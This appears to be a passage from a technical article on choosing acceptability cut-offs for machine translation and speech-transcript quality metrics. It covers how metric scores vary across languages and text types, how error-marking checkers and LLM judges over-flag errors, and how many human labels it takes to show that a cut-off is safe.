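Garland and Berger even had to choose what counted as an error-free translation. Some of the older translations had two sets of annotations. For these, the two scores had to average at least 85, but only one set had to contain no marked errors. Requiring both sets to contain none would have made fewer of the same translations acceptable.

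### One cut-off across languages

The organisers warn against applying 85 to human scores from other sources without checking it. Metric scores are even harder to carry over. The table gives average scores for the 2025 translations that humans rated highest, in five of the seven language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues examined. Lower is better for MetricX-24, and higher is better in the other columns.

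| Language pair | Human score | MetricX-24 (0 to 25) | CometKiwi-XL (0 to 1) | xCOMET-XL (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 98.7 | 3.98 | 0.550 | 0.446 |
| English to Chinese | 98.9 | 5.03 | 0.650 | 0.463 |
| English to Japanese | 98.4 | 6.11 | 0.681 | 0.513 |
| English to Estonian | 88.9 | 8.26 | 0.697 | 0.564 |
| English to Icelandic | 83.4 | 7.57 | 0.647 | 0.520 |

People gave the Czech-to-German and English-to-Japanese translations almost the same average score, but a MetricX cut-off of 5 would accept a typical German translation and reject a typical Japanese one. A CometKiwi-XL cut-off of 0.6 would be worse, rejecting the average German translation (human score 98.7 out of 100) and accepting the average Icelandic one (83.4). The xCOMET averages are all close to the middle of its scale, even for translations that people considered nearly perfect.

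Some of the mismatch may come from the human scores, since different people judged each language and one group may have been more generous. The source texts also differ between the Czech and English pairs. A shared cut-off is no safer to use even if these differences explain part of the mismatch.

A metric's scores also depend on the kind of text. In the references that Kanojia and colleagues selected for 2026, the average MetricX score, where lower is better, was 2.0 for spoken documents and 8.8 for news documents. MetricX scored speech one utterance at a time and news one paragraph at a time, and a longer passage has more room for errors, so the gap doesn't show that the speech translations were better. Where the selector had chosen a specialised open model for a spoken document, people rated the result 24 points below the strongest systems.

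A developer could instead accept a fixed share of translations in each language, such as the top fifth. This avoids comparing scores between languages, but a fifth of the translations would pass even if all of them were bad. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for translation quality in mostly South Asian languages, sets nearly all of its difficulty cut-offs separately for each language pair, which can change what a cut-off means. For English to Tamil, one cut-off was 0.05, and almost all the translations it selected needed no editing.

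### A cut-off for speech transcripts

Speech recognition has the same difficulty. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues know of no evidence for a universal threshold of acceptability, and they expect it to vary with the reader and the context. They needed one anyway, because they wanted to turn SemDist, which compares the meaning of whole sentences, into something easier to interpret. Their method counts how many corrections a transcript needs before SemDist rates it as close enough to the correct one:

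1. Calculate SemDist between the faulty transcript and the correct one. Lower is better.
2. If the result is above the cut-off, try correcting each error on its own, then every pair of errors, and so on.
3. Stop when a corrected version falls below the cut-off. The score is the number of corrections it needed.

A transcript with five errors has 32 possible versions, so the search becomes slow for transcripts with many errors. A single correction can also make a transcript worse. If the correct text contains "state-of-the-art" and the transcript has "state of the art" as four separate words, replacing only the first word gives "state-of-the-art of the art".

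Bañeras-Roux and colleagues chose the cut-off that best reproduced people's choices between two transcripts in the French HATS data. When they counted corrected words, a cut-off of 0.024 matched the unanimous human choices 67.9% of the time. At 0.004, agreement was 63.6%, because nearly every error had to be corrected and the method became similar to word error rate, which reaches 62.5%. At 0.4, agreement was 30.9%, because many transcripts needed no correction and tied at zero. SemDist without a cut-off reached 88.8%.

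The cut-off of 0.024 is useful for counting errors in a way that roughly follows people's preferences, but there is little reason to think it marks the point where a transcript becomes acceptable. The participants only chose the better of two transcripts, and nobody asked them whether either was good enough. When the researchers counted corrected characters instead of words, the best cut-off they report was 0.0095, yet a reader's standard of acceptability shouldn't depend on that choice.

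Bañeras-Roux and colleagues mention another collection of transcripts that would suit the purpose better, because its annotators labelled each transcript as an exact match, useful, wrong or nonsense.

### Looking for errors instead of scoring

An error-marking metric passes an output if it finds no errors, but this still involves a cut-off for how small a fault must be before the metric ignores it. On the best human-rated translations of 2025, Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for a human annotator. It also tended to label errors major or critical when people considered them minor. For some East Asian languages, it marked about 40 times as many errors as people did.

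A few falsely marked errors have little effect on a ranking if all the systems receive them equally often. But if a translation must have no marked errors to be accepted, one false mark is enough to reject a good translation. If a checker wrongly marks 5% of good sentences, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless passage of ten sentences has a 60% chance of passing.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, found that their LLM judge, built from GPT-4.1-mini, flagged false errors while they were developing it. The judge checks fluency and accuracy separately, then looks for names and terms whose translations change within a document. In early runs, it marked the translations of "um" and "uh" in speech transcripts as errors, so they instructed it to ignore such words. They also discarded the mildest consistency errors because the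 judge kept marking ordinary grammatical endings as inconsistent terminology.

In their results, adding the consistency check changed about 10% of the segment scores but only 0.7% of the error-free verdicts, presumably because most of the affected segments already had other errors. The overall ranking of systems stayed the same.

Automatic checkers still have difficulty finding translation errors accurately. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 of them with professional annotations from WMT's 2025 competition, giving each marked error partial credit according to how much of it overlapped with a human mark. The best checker, a prompted Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, had a precision of 17% and a recall of 31%. Human annotators also disagree about where errors are. On English-to-German translations from 2022, two other sets of human annotations had precisions of 39% and 43% and recalls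 of 44% and 45%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 33% and a recall of 30%.

These figures may understate how well the checkers judge acceptability. If a translation has one error and the checker marks a different, harmless phrase, it gets no credit for finding the error, even though it correctly rejects the translation. The result is still of little help to an editor who has to fix the text, because the wrong phrase is marked.

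Averaging the results can also favour a checker that finds too little. A common method is to calculate an F-score for each translation and average the scores. A checker that marks nothing gets 1 on every translation without human marks and 0 on the rest, so it would average 0.77 on the test set where 77% of the translations had no marks. Perrella and colleagues confirmed the problem by deleting some of their checkers' marks at random, which raised the average F-score. One checker with a recall below 6% ranked first of 13 under this method and last when they pooled all the marks before calculating the F-score.

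The labels may miss errors. WMT's error-free labels come from error span annotation, and Perrella and colleagues note that annotators using it tend to mark fewer errors than those using the more detailed MQM scheme. The WMT checkers they examined had an average precision of 10% against error span annotation and 22% against MQM. The language pairs differ between the two, which may account for part of the gap. But a checker would still be penalised for finding a real error that the annotator overlooked.

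### What a reliable cut-off costs

The most direct remedy is to have people label the kind of outputs the metric will score, then set the cut-off from those labels. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026), which deals with filtering translations in many languages, chooses a metric and a cut-off separately for each translation direction. A fair test of the cut-off needs a second set of labels, because the chosen value will partly fit chance patterns in the first set.

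Showing that a cut-off is safe takes many labels. If people check n accepted outputs and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that the share of bad ones is below about

3 / n

A company that wants to show that fewer than 1% of its published translations are bad needs to check about 300 accepted ones and find no failures. Doing this separately for three kinds of text in each of ten languages takes 9,000 labels, and more if some of the translations fail. To estimate recall, the company must label rejected translations as well. It would also need to repeat at least some of this work whenever it changed the translation system, because a new system makes different mistakes.

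Suitable annotators may not be available. For Northern Sámi, Garland and Berger had no human labels and didn't speak the language. They treated 1,000 existing translations as error-free and damaged another 1,000 by adding or removing words, introducing punctuation errors and inserting source text. They acknowledge that this is a poor substitute for real data. Deliberate damage is probably much easier to detect than the subtle mistakes of a strong system.

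People can also review only the outputs on which the metric is least certain. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Garland and Berger, treats the choice of cut-off as a balance between risk and cost. In the simplest case, where a reviewer catches every fault, an output is worth reviewing if

probability that it is bad > cost of a review / cost of publishing a bad output

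If publishing a bad translation costs 20 times as much as reviewing a translation, people should review everything with more than a 5% chance of being bad. To do this, they need to turn the metric's scores into probabilities, which again requires local labels. For example, they could check what share of labelled translations with similar scores were bad. Reviewers are also likely to disagree most about borderline translations, so one quick opinion on each may not be enough.

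Choosing which outputs to review within a fixed budget demands less of a metric than judging acceptability, because the metric only has to rank the riskiest outputs first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) takes this approach to English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It aims to direct a limited number of human reviews to the passages most likely to need correction, and it explicitly doesn't certify the rest as correct. A metric that ranks translations of different passages well can help with this even if a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of quality. But if reviewers have time for 10% of the passages and 30% contain errors, at least two-thirds of the faulty passages will go unreviewed, however good the ranking is.

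Neither approach catches bad outputs that score highly on the metric. The fluent Russian translation that Kanojia and colleagues found in place of a Kazakh one had the best score of all the candidates, so a reviewer who checked only low or borderline scores would not have seen it. Also reviewing a random sample of accepted outputs helps, but mainly with common faults. If a fault affects one output in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 26% chance of including an example.
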